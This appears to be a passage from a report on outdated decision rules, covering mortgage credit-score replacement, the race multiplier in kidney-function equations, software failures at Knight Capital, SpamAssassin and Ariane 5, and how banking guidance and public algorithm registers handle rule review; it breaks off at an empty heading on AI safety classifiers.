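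Getting those paired scores took years. The companies published historical VantageScore 4.0 scores for their loans in July 2024. Five trade groups had told FHFA in a joint letter, the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Release of Historical Credit Score Data* (2024), that the planned release would be insufficient. For FICO 10T, the companies first needed a contract with FICO, which they reached in December 2025, according to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). The data followed in July 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) said the agreement removed the final obstacle, though the target for general use was still almost three years away.

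Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use a price grid to charge lenders a fee that depends partly on the borrower's score, so replacing the score also meant deciding which fee to charge for each new score. At first, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* that from October 2026 both scores share one grid with no subtraction. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The fee for such a borrower was previously based on a score of 688 and is now based on 708.

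The common grid is itself a new decision rule, based on the assumption that the same number means about the same risk on both scores. The earlier subtraction suggests that officials recently believed otherwise. Anyone reviewing the grid in ten years would want to know what evidence persuaded them to make the change.

Letting lenders choose between scores adds to the difficulty. A borrower might score 680 on one model and 720 on the other but have the risk of a typical 700. If lenders always submit the higher score, the default rate at 720 rises, although neither model has changed. FHFA's 2022 plan avoided this by requiring both scores on every loan. The 2025 plan dropped that requirement, and Milliman, an actuarial firm, calculated that the companies would have to charge higher fees to bring in the same revenue if lenders could choose.

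In 2022, FHFA acknowledged that replacing Classic FICO would be "a lengthy and costly undertaking", according to agency documents quoted in *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie, Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring*, by the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to change their underwriting, loan delivery, pricing and investor disclosures, and thousands of lenders and software suppliers would have to follow.

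Many lenders saw no reason to hurry to adopt VantageScore 4.0. Melissa Cohn, a mortgage executive with 44 years in the business, told Once (2026), in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, that her firm would stay with FICO until forced to change. Others moved quickly, and in September 2026 VantageScore 4.0 appeared on 37% of the conventional applications in Fannie Mae's system, though a lender may obtain that score and then submit the FICO score instead.

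FICO also had little reason to withdraw a product that lenders had to buy. In *The FICO Score is Built to Last*, FICO says it keeps supporting decades-old versions because they still rank borrowers well and customers still use them. Bill Pulte, FHFA's director, says FICO has raised its price by 1,800% since 2020, and he has campaigned for VantageScore mainly as a source of competition. A new score could break up FICO's monopoly without predicting any better than the old one.

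### Do the newer scores predict better?

FICO sells both Classic FICO and FICO 10T. VantageScore belongs to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three credit bureaus that supply the data for all these scores. Each seller has published figures that favour its own score. According to National Mortgage Professional's *New Salvo in Credit Score Wars*, FICO claimed that 10T finds 18% more defaulters in the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers, compared with 3.4% more for VantageScore 4.0. VantageScore claimed that its model identifies 13.3% more defaults than Classic FICO. If both companies used Classic FICO as the baseline, VantageScore's estimate of its advantage is about four times FICO's.

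Much of the difference comes from how each seller ran the test. VantageScore used 2019 loans to borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. According to National Mortgage Professional's *'Great Credit Score War' Heats Up*, researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objected to that limit and to VantageScore's use of different methods to combine the three bureaus' scores for each model.

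Selecting people by the Classic FICO limit of 720 removes much of the variation that lets Classic FICO distinguish them, while VantageScore keeps most of its own. Classic FICO will therefore look worse in that group even if the two models are equally good overall. Similarly, if a lender refused everyone with a late payment, late payments would predict nothing among its borrowers, because none of them would have one.

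According to an article in National Mortgage News, when AEI's researchers used the full sample, Classic FICO did slightly better on two measures and VantageScore on the third, and all the differences were small. VantageScore replied that even in AEI's figures, the tenth of borrowers its score ranked riskiest accounted for 32.9% of defaults, against 32.0% for Classic FICO. It argued that a 3% improvement is enormous on a portfolio worth trillions, and defended its sample as a test on the borrowers who carry most of the risk. VantageScore is right that a small improvement in ranking can be worth a lot of money, but 0.9 percentage points is far less than its headline 13.3%. The same article cites an Urban Institute study that found a difference of about one percentage point in the lowest-scoring tenth. VantageScore disputes that study too, arguing in *Missing the Mark* that its results obscured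 a clear advantage among low scorers.

The evidence for FICO 10T is better, though less independent than FICO suggests. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), a Milliman study that FICO commissioned, ranked it first on every measure and for every mortgage type. In July 2026 Milliman repeated the exercise on the companies' public loan data in *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (2026). FICO calls this second analysis independent and reports that it also favoured 10T.

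Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bear the losses and sell no credit scores to lenders, reached a similar view earlier. They recommended only 10T of the five models in their 2021 assessment, but FHFA overruled them by adding VantageScore 4.0, according to National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. FHFA released the documents under a freedom-of-information request but blacked out nearly all the analysis. The recommendation was based on costs and operations as well as accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about prediction than FICO's claim that 10T "won the competition" suggests.

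On present evidence, 10T probably ranks borrowers somewhat better than Classic FICO, and VantageScore 4.0 ranks them about equally well or a little better. FHFA says both are more accurate than the old model. Classic FICO still ranks borrowers well for a score built on data from the late 1990s. The default rate at each score has changed since then, but investors and the two companies kept counting defaults and adjusting prices, so they were correcting for the change all along without rebuilding the score.

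### The applicants who are missing

All these tests use only loans that lenders made. The public files cover nearly 50 million mortgages, and almost none went to borrowers with a Classic FICO score under 620. FICO calls this a "home-court disadvantage" for the old score and estimates that the missing applicants can reduce its measured performance by as much as 15%. FICO benefits from this argument, but the reasoning is sound and is the same as for the 720 limit.

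The missing applicants also make borrowers with a given score on the newer models look less risky than they are. Suppose a tester counts defaults among people with a VantageScore between 620 and 640. Everyone in the files with such a score also had a Classic FICO score of at least 620. People with a VantageScore of 630 and a Classic FICO score of 580 would probably default more often, because the lower score is further evidence of risk, but the files contain none of them. A lender that used these files to set its VantageScore cut-off would therefore expect too few defaults.

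Like the invented lender's records, the files cannot show how many refused applicants would have repaid. They also leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Some people had no Classic FICO score because it requires at least six months of credit history, whereas VantageScore can produce a score after one month. Comparing how well two models rank the same borrowers does not measure the advantage of scoring more people.

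Removing the 620 minimum will start to fill the gap. Loans from the end of 2025 will reach the 24-month mark around the start of 2028, and analysts will then have outcomes for some low scorers. But the companies' automated systems will have approved all of these borrowers, so analysts will still learn little about the applicants those systems turned down.

The files also leave out the 2008 crisis, because they begin in April 2013. *Historical Credit Score Files*, from Fannie Mae, explains that the bureaus have no consistent records of changing balances before that year. The files do cover the pandemic, but the government let borrowers postpone payments then, which blurred the difference between good and bad risks. Only the old score has been in actual use during a housing crash.

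### Race in the kidney equations

Even with the missing outcomes, a lender might not settle whether a score is stale. In kidney medicine, doctors can measure true kidney function in anyone, whatever the score predicts, but a disputed rule still lasted 22 years.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter in a minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it takes hours and requires an injected tracer, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

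Levey and colleagues (1999), in *A More Accurate Method To Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate from Serum Creatinine*, fitted an equation to 1,628 patients with kidney disease, about 12% of them Black. At the same creatinine, age, sex and other blood values, Black patients' measured GFR averaged about 18% higher, so the researchers multiplied the estimate by 1.18 for any Black patient. They cited earlier studies reporting greater average muscle mass in Black people. A shorter version of the equation used 1.21, and its main successor, in 2009, used 1.16. Laboratories widely adopted these equations, and many printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else.

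The rule assumed that an average difference among a few hundred research patients held for everyone a clinic recorded as Black, however muscular they were. It mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, an adult can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant before needing dialysis if their GFR is 20 or lower. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gave a GFR of 18.6 if the clinic recorded him as white, so he qualified. If it recorded him as Black, the equation gave 21.5, and he had to wait until his kidneys got worse.

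Medical students and doctors questioned the multiplier, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using it in 2017. Eneanya, Yang and Reese (2019), in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Using Race to Estimate Kidney Function*, argued that race is a poor stand-in for biology and that the higher estimates could delay specialist care and transplants. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) included the equation in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a survey of medical formulas that adjust for race. A task force of the two main American kidney organisations took up the question that year and recommended a new equation without race in September 2021.

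*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) tested the alternatives on 4,050 people from 12 studies not used to build the equations. The table gives the median error in GFR units.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
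| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation came within 30% of the measured value for about 87% of people in both groups, compared with about 85% of Black participants and 90% of others for the old one. The new equation was therefore no more accurate overall. Its errors were similar in size for both groups but in opposite directions, while the old equation had been nearly right for one group and too high for the other. An equation that also used cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, was more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups, but laboratories measured cystatin C much less often.

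Tests against outcomes showed that the race multiplier overestimated kidney function in Black participants. But they would also have supported keeping some multiplier, because deleting it nearly doubled the size of the error in that group. Deciding whether a formula should use race at all, and whether overestimating kidney function is worse than underestimating it, requires judging fairness and the consequences for patients. Analysts who rechecked only the equation's accuracy could have kept approving it.

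For the man in the example, the 2021 equation gives 19.7, so he qualifies whatever race the clinic recorded. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list in 2022. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to backdate their waiting time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received an average of two years' credit toward their waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since had a transplant. The correction could not help people who had died before 2023, or those whose doctors never referred them for a transplant because the estimate made their kidneys look too healthy.

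## Incidents in which an old rule suddenly mattered

Classic FICO and the kidney equation lasted for decades partly because their errors were modest and spread over many people. Other old rules do no visible harm for years, until something around them changes and they cause an accident within minutes. Investigators can then reconstruct the failure from logs, emails and code, sometimes to a fraction of a second. The accidents below involved a stockbroker, an email filter and a rocket.

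### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The main record of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router filled each customer's order in smaller pieces, so it had to count the shares it bought and stop when the order was full. An old function called Power Peg did this until Knight stopped using it in 2003, but nobody deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept buying after the order was full.

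The old rule was to run Power Peg on any order whose flag, a yes-or-no marker, was set to yes. It assumed that only orders meant for Power Peg would be marked that way. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same flag. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check.

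On the morning of 1 August, Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. From 8:01 a.m., these orders caused an internal system to email a group of employees the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this to the router, which turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. It lost over $460 million.

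Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left Power Peg to handle the flagged orders there too. The mistake was natural, since engineers usually suspect the newest code first, but the fault was in Power Peg, which had been idle for nine years.

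Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider how to stop other systems from sending wrong orders. Its regular reviews of trading controls never covered unused code on the servers. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as the first case under a 2010 rule on controlling access to the markets.

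### SpamAssassin, 1 January 2010

SpamAssassin is free software that filters junk email. Each of its rules adds points to messages that have a particular feature, and by default a message with five points counts as spam. The rule FH_DATE_PAST_20XX looked for dates far in the future. A reader commenting under *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010), on the Linux news site LWN, explains that some spammers postdate their messages to keep them at the top of the inbox.

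The SpamAssassin rule quoted in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam* (Romero, 2010) matched any year from 2010 to 2099. It was based on the assumption that the current year was earlier than 2010.

The rule probably dates from about 2006, because it treated a message with no date as coming from that year. Its name also follows the pattern in *Fred's Collection of Rules File 001* (2006), a set of 442 rules that Tarasevicius was still updating that December. Until the end of 2009 the rule caught only misdated messages, so it was useful and did almost no harm. An automatic scoring program gave it about 3.5 points, which is a lot for one rule when five points are enough to mark a message as spam.

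Lee Maguire noticed the problem 14 months before the date arrived. In *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010), the developer who handled the correction calls the fix trivial. The developer corrected the main development copy of SpamAssassin but forgot to correct the 3.2 series, the stable version people were running, and nobody else noticed.

On 1 January 2010, SpamAssassin's date rule began to match nearly all new mail. It added as much as 3.6 points to each message, according to the project's announcement, *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010). A message then needed only about 1.5 points from other rules to count as spam. In an example that Sebenste (2010) posted to a mailing list, a message with its subject in capitals scored 5.2, including 3.4 from the date rule. Without that rule, it would have scored 1.8 and reached the inbox.

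According to the developer, 2% of genuine mail was wrongly marked as spam in the first 13 hours of the year. The project released corrected rules at about 19:00 UTC that day. Mail server operators still had to fetch them, and Romero found that the update tool did not always work.

The corrected rule matched years from 2020 onwards, so it would fail in the same way in 2020, as LWN's readers quickly pointed out. A better rule compares the date on a message with the date the server received it, so it works in any year and needs no expiry date. SpamAssassin already had such a rule, which looked for dates at least four days ahead, so the faulty one was unnecessary. Apache SpamAssassin (2010) records two tests in February 2010 of a similar rule for dates more than four months ahead. In the later test, it matched 0.55% of spam and 0.004% of genuine mail.

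The project did retire old rules. Comments in Tarasevicius's file show that developers removed one because it "now hits nothing" in an October 2007 test, and others because they caught genuine mail. The date rule would have passed both checks on 31 December 2009, since it was still catching spam and almost no genuine mail was dated 2010.

### Ariane 5, 4 June 1996

The first Ariane 5 broke up while running the alignment function that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4, along with its 50-second running time in flight mode. Before launch, this function calculates which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. If it keeps running in flight, it treats the rocket's movement as sensor error.

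The software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which grew with the rocket's sideways speed, and copied it into a 16-bit field that could hold nothing above 32,767. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's timeline counts from the ignition of the main engine.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −3 | The guidance units enter flight mode and the 50-second period starts |
| About +7 | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
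| +36.7 | Horizontal bias becomes too large for its field, and the backup guidance unit shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| About +37 | The main computer reads the active unit's error report as flight data and swivels the engine nozzles as far as they will go |
| +39 | The rocket breaks up |
| +47 | The alignment function would have stopped |

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because protection takes computing time and they had set a target of using no more than 80% of the guidance computer's capacity. They were right that Ariane 4's flight path would keep horizontal bias well below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

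A second assumption turned the error into an accident. The specification required a guidance unit to shut down after any software error because the designers had been thinking about random hardware faults, which would probably leave the other unit working. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so the same error had already shut down the backup. According to the Board, the designers treated software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

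The engineers planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they thought the units should already count as fully tested. The Board accepted that the reasons were technically valid but thought it risky to rely on the units' earlier use on Ariane 4. The journalist Furniss reported that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, but none of them had followed a path like Ariane 5's.

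By December 1996, the European Space Agency put the additional cost of getting Ariane 5 ready for service at 313 million ECU, the unit that later became the euro (ESA, 1996). Replacing the four science satellites on board cost another 214 million (ESA, *Cluster will fly again!*, 1997).

### The traces that existed beforehand

Knight's clearest clue was the 97 emails, which named a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. But their wording, "Power Peg disabled," might have reassured someone who knew that Power Peg was obsolete. Knight could also have found the missing counter at any time from 2005 on by running the function once. The SEC thought that a written procedure for retesting could have exposed it then, and that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the accident.

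SpamAssassin left a much more explicit trace, because somebody had understood the problem and written a correction. Anyone comparing the development copy with the 3.2 series would have found one line that differed. The correction didn't reach the people running the software because nobody was responsible for making sure it did. The developer was working in their spare time.

The Ariane 5 source code protected four variables but not three similar ones. A reviewer who saw this could have asked why, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board thought the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption behind the unprotected variables from outside reviewers. The project had the new rocket's planned flight path, which was the information needed to test that assumption. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

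These traces are easier to see after an accident. The SEC order does not include the number of automatic emails Knight's staff received on an ordinary morning, and 97 may not have stood out. Ariane's reviewers had dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures. An investigator starts from the accident and looks for signs of it, and so will not find similar signs that led to nothing. To know whether unread error messages or unexplained gaps in protection are good warnings, somebody would have to count how often they occur in systems that never fail.

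Some organisations also learned more from their accidents than others. SpamAssassin's first fix only postponed the problem to 2020, and Knight had responded just as narrowly to its 2011 loss. The Ariane board went much further, recommending that no software function run in flight unless the rocket needs it, that engineers identify the hidden assumptions in all flight software, and that they give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code.

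Investigations like these tend to cover rules that fail suddenly and do serious damage. If SpamAssassin's date rule had added 0.35 points instead of 3.5, it would have been just as wrong on 1 January 2010, but only messages that already had at least 4.65 points would have been marked as spam. Sebenste's message would have scored 2.15 and arrived normally. A few people would have lost an occasional email, and probably nobody would have written about it.

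Whether a fault causes a sudden failure can also depend on how the software handles it. Ariane's software treated the oversized number as an error and shut down the guidance unit, which gave investigators an exact moment to work back from. The invented lender's two-digit month field has a similar fault, but COBOL continues with the shortened number, and the only sign of trouble is an undeserved refusal letter. Small daily errors, such as the UK's pension underpayments, also give investigators no exact moment to start from.

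## Inventories, registers and duties to review

A rule that does a little harm every day may never cause an accident that prompts a review, so somebody has to go looking for it. That person needs a list of the rules the organisation runs, and probably a duty to check them, since the work is dull and never urgent. Governments and banks keep lists, and some laws and guidance impose such duties, but the lists mostly cover computer systems and the duties mostly concern statistical models. The lender's "refuse if under 620" is neither a system nor a model, so it may fall outside both.

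### Counting old systems

The GAO reviewed the US government's oldest critical computer systems in 2019 and again in July 2025. *GAO Reconfirms Federal IT Must Be Modernized*, by the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste, describes the 2025 method. The GAO asked agencies to name their three most critical legacy systems in need of replacement and received 69 responses. It scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, cybersecurity risk and operating cost, and reported on the 11 with the highest scores.

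Ten agencies own those 11 systems. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the youngest, at the Interior Department, is 23 years old, and the oldest, at the Defense Department, is 60. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven run with known security weaknesses. The GAO did not name the systems, to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. In the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), GAO auditor Kevin Walsh said that they deal with matters such as tax processing, biometrics and the control of dams and power plants, and that many of the staff who knew how to maintain such systems had retired or left.

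By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of the ten systems on the 2019 list, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. Agencies had written nine plans for the 11 systems on the new list, but only three included everything the GAO looks for: a timetable, a description of the work and a way to shut down the old system. The White House budget office drafted guidance on old systems in 2016 but never finished it, so the GAO has asked Congress to require the plans by law.

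This review is useful, but it counts systems, not rules. Age, security and cost are good reasons to replace a machine, but an agency can measure all three without knowing whether the machine's decisions are still right. A 60-year-old tax program may contain rules updated last year. Australia's penalty system would have scored very low for age, since it was four years old when Parliament changed one word of the law and made the system's cancellations unlawful.

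The *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 21 April, would produce a fuller list. The chief information officer of each large agency would have a year to list every legacy system the agency uses. The budget office would decide what to record. The bill's suggested items are the system's name, the office it supports, its links to newer systems, its last update, its yearly cost, its supplier and its expected replacement date. They do not include which decisions the system makes, which law those decisions rest on or who understands them.

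Agencies would also have to write a modernisation plan within two years and a new one every five years after that. But the Act would expire six years after becoming law, before a second plan was due. The bill provides no new money and exempts national security systems.

H.R. 8408 has made little progress. MeriTalk's *House Bill Takes Aim at Cutting Federal Agency Legacy IT Tech* reported no matching bill in the Senate, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 8408* showed it still in committee in June 2026. A second House bill, H.R. 2985, would renew a fund for replacing old systems and, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up*, require each agency to make an inventory. FedScoop reported that it left committee by 42 votes to none, but on 23 July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985* was still urging Congress to pass it.

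CGI (2026) thinks that language models can now find the rules in old code in hours, plus weeks of checking by people, where a team of contractors used to need eighteen months. CGI sells modernisation work to agencies, so it has an interest in their believing this. But if the claim is even roughly true, it is no longer absurd to ask agencies to list their rules as well as their systems.

### Filters that employers knew about

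The best-known evidence that organisations knowingly keep bad rules comes from hiring. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and more than 8,000 people who had no job or fewer hours than they wanted.

Most of the employers used software to filter or rank applicants. For highly skilled jobs, 88% of the executives agreed that their process rejected qualified people who did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For jobs that need some training but no university degree, 94% agreed. Nearly half of the employers screened out anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, whatever the reason.

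These figures give the share of executives who believed that their company wrongly rejected applicants. Nobody measured the share of applicants wrongly rejected. The survey also does not establish that the filters were once right. The six-month rule may be outdated, because it assumes that a long employment gap reveals something about the worker. That assumption became weaker after the pandemic put millions of capable people out of work at once in 2020.

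An employer has little reason to act on what it knows, because it can fill the job as long as enough applicants get through. Like the lender, it has no record of what it missed. The researchers recommended rewriting old job descriptions and filtering for a few necessary skills instead of excluding people on many grounds.

Later work suggests that deleting a filter may not be enough either. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) studied jobs for which large firms had stopped asking for a degree, and found that the share of new workers without one rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Across the US economy, the change affected fewer than one in 700 hires in 2023. Many hiring managers apparently went on applying the rule after their firms had removed it from job advertisements.

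### Regulation B

Lenders have a legal duty to retest under Regulation B, which implements an anti-discrimination law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Reserve wrote the regulation. In 2011 a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took over responsibility for it and reissued it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

The regulation sets conditions for calling a credit scoring system "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender, or whoever built the system, must have compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The system must serve the lender's legitimate business interests, and its builders must have used accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep its predictive ability. A lender that buys a system from someone else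 must meet the same conditions.

The last condition is almost exactly the duty needed to address stale cut-offs, but the penalty for ignoring it is small. A lender whose system qualifies may award points for an applicant's age, provided it does not count age against people aged 62 or over. A system that doesn't qualify is still lawful, but the regulation classes it as "judgmental", and the lender may use age only to work out something else that bears on repayment. A lender that never scored age therefore has little to lose under this provision when it lets its scorecard lapse.

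The official commentary on the regulation sets no interval for revalidation. Its two examples of a suitable check are looking at the delinquency rate in each score band and comparing recent applicants with the population on which the lender validated the system, known as a population stability check. Only the delinquency check would reveal that defaults at 620 had halved.

### What the 2011 banking guidance asked for

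Bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve and the OCC went further in their joint *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. They told banks to review every model they use, from credit scores to the valuation of securities, "at least annually".

The Federal Reserve's text allowed the yearly review to "simply affirm previous validation work" and recommended a complete validation at a fixed interval chosen by the bank. This was milder than the duty to validate every model every year that people often describe. Even so, a scheduled review makes somebody open the file on a stale rule when nothing has gone wrong, which no alarm can do.

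The 2011 guidance also identified several of the obstacles that keep old rules in place. It warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them, and may take favourable results as a sign that the model is sound. It advised banks to test models in good times too, when estimates of risk tend to get too optimistic, and to track overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. If overrides are frequent or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

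### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The main differences for old decision rules are these.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates |
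| What it leaves out | More qualitative methods, which still needed "a rigorous control process" | Simple arithmetic, as in spreadsheets; deterministic rule-based processes and software with no such theory behind them; generative and agentic AI |
| Review | Each model at least once a year | No set interval |
| Overrides | Track and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
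| Size of bank | Any, in proportion to its use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank departs from it | Refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to control them through their general risk management. In April the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

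Dropping "recently retired" models from the inventory is a small change, but Knight's accident makes it look more important. Knight was a broker, not a bank, but the accident came from a function it had stopped using nine years earlier, which a list of models in use would not have included.

The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks, and advances in modelling. They want each bank to put its effort where its risk is, since a practice that suits one bank may be wasteful at another. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the old guidance had led to heavy spending on validation cycles and paperwork, and that banks and regulators had come to think people were applying it more rigidly than its writers intended. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that it did not require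 them to validate models every year.

Some of this is persuasive. By the arithmetic used earlier for the lender, a full review of every small rule every year would cost far more than its findings were worth. Some of the exclusions also already existed in practice. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a 2021 statement did not count simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor as models, nor software that adds up a customer's cash transactions for the $10,000 report.

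The best argument against the new guidance is in the 2011 text, which called spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves "particularly prone to model risk". The new text excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The warning about users who do not question favourable results also still holds, and the yearly review forced them to question those results. Under the new guidance, a bank chooses how often to review its models, and the people choosing are often the ones who find the present results convenient. Sullivan & Cromwell broadly welcome the flexibility but advise care because banks that depend heavily on outside suppliers' models are no longer explicitly expected to plan for losing them.

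### Where the lender's rules fall

It is debatable whether the exclusion covers the lender's cut-off, because it applies only to rule-based processes with no theory behind their "design or use". If the lender has lost the analyst's table but still relies on 620 to keep defaults near 10%, it is relying on a statistical theory about what the rule achieves, so a careful reader could conclude that the cut-off is still part of a model. A reader with a long list of models and a small budget could conclude the opposite. Nobody enforces the guidance, so nobody is likely to correct either reader.

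The 2011 definition was not much clearer on this point. A cut-off produces a refusal, which is hardly a "quantitative estimate", so some banks probably left cut-offs out of their inventories before 2026 as well. A bank can now quote a sentence to support this. Orrick expects banks to reassess their inventories and suggests that they may remove simple rule-based tools.

Even a rule that stays on the list may get little attention. Under SR 26-2, a bank decides how closely to watch a model partly by its exposure, meaning how much the bank's business depends on the model's output. The guidance suggests portfolio size as one measure of exposure. That measure suits a model that prices existing loans, but it leaves out the people the 620 rule wrongly refuses, because they have no loans with the lender. By the same measure, the branch 14 rule has zero exposure because it only refuses people.

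The lender might also use a language model to read application forms and fill in the program's fields. The guidance would then clearly cover the bought-in credit score, but it would leave out the language model before it as too new, and perhaps the comparison with 620 after it as too simple. An error in either the language model or the comparison could lead the lender to refuse the same applicant.

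Regulation B binds lenders of every size, and its definition of a scoring system is wider. It covers any system that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant", according to the text in the legal database Lexaris. A plain cut-off on a credit score seems to fit. The only binding duty to revalidate an old cut-off at a small lender may therefore be one that protects the right to score age.

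### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use so that outsiders can examine them too. Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments must publish who owns each tool, why they use it, how they maintain it, which data it uses, how people oversee its decisions and what could go wrong.

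Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 records that January, almost a year after the requirement took effect.

The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022, partly in response to a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Agencies enter each algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement and risk management. Publication was voluntary at first, with a law to follow.

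For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. These figures are self-reported, so they leave out any system that respondents did not know about or did not think of as AI.

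Examining individual algorithms takes more work and finds more. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the same court tested nine algorithms against basic requirements in areas such as bias, security and clear responsibility, and six failed.

The two registers also differ in what they include. The British standard describes an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", so the State Pension rule, which was very simple, would probably never have qualified. American bank supervisors later chose the same adjective. The Dutch register includes simple rule-based calculations as well as machine learning, and it has a field for the legal basis, which directly covers one kind of founding assumption.

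That field would not have been enough in the Australian case. An entry written in 2018 would have accurately cited the section of the Act and described automatic cancellation. From 8 April 2022 it would have been as outdated as the program, unless someone had the job of checking the register against each new law.

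## Experiments on ageing AI safety classifiers

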